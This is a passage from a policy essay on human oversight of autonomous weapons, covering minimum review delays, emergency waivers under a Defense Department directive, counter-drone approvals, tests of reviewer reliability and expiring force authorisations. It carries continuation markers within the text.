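A rival may not accept such limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that a five-second minimum would put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia had systems that attacked at machine speed. But it argues that American forces already live with delays, such as slow data links, and that even the fast Aegis and Patriot defences leave supervisors a few seconds. These examples show that forces can tolerate a delay today, but they don't show that forces could tolerate one against a faster enemy.

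A better reply is that many of these limits don't slow a force down. Legislators can write an authorisation before the war, and where munitions limit the pace of operations, reviewers have time to spare. In cyber defence or a fight between drone swarms, review may in fact slow a force down. No reply seems adequate in those cases unless both sides accept the same limit and can check that the other is keeping to it. Checking would be very hard, because a delay is a software setting that either side could remove overnight.

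Delay can also lead to deaths in defence. Systems that protect vehicles from rockets work in milliseconds, so exempting them is right. Drones are a harder case. In September 2026 Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone equipment and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using it. Any refusal must now come with a signed explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The order is reasonable for troops under attack by drones. Because it covers the approval of equipment and not individual shots, it is compatible with careful review of strikes on buildings or people. For defences that can mistake an aircraft for a missile, though, any rule will lead to some deaths, whether from delay or from error.

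Emergency exceptions can make a rule ineffective, as the waivable review in the weapons directive and the emergency of 1979 suggest. Exceptions are harder to abuse if they expire within days, if a named official signs each one, and if Congress sees them promptly. Congress has considered a clause, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, that would require notice of each waiver within 30 days. Though quick for an official report, that is slow for a war, since American forces struck more than 11,000 targets in Iran in 29 days. Notice also achieves nothing if the majority in Congress does not object to the waivers.

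An approval made in seconds may be empty, but it can also be a real decision. At the congressional hearing on military AI, the commission described how Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk in 2004, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's eyes and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had only moments to decide, but he could see what he needed to judge the situation, and he had the authority to refuse to shoot.

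Someone reading a confidence score on a screen may have more time but less information. The armed forces could test how reliable such approvals are by inserting known false targets into exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject, as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. If reviewers approve nearly all of the false targets, a longer minimum review time will not help much, and they need better information or fewer targets each.

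Voters cannot consent in advance to what they cannot foresee. The legislators who voted to authorise force in 2001 did not know that it would be used against groups that did not yet exist. An expiry date is the best remedy, because it makes legislators decide again once people know more. Narrow wording also helps, because anything the authorisation does not mention needs a new vote. Neither works for a result that becomes irreversible before the first expiry date. To prevent such a result, a legislature would have to forbid the act beforehand, when it knows least about the ban's drawbacks. The people targeted by an operation usually have no vote on any of these rules.
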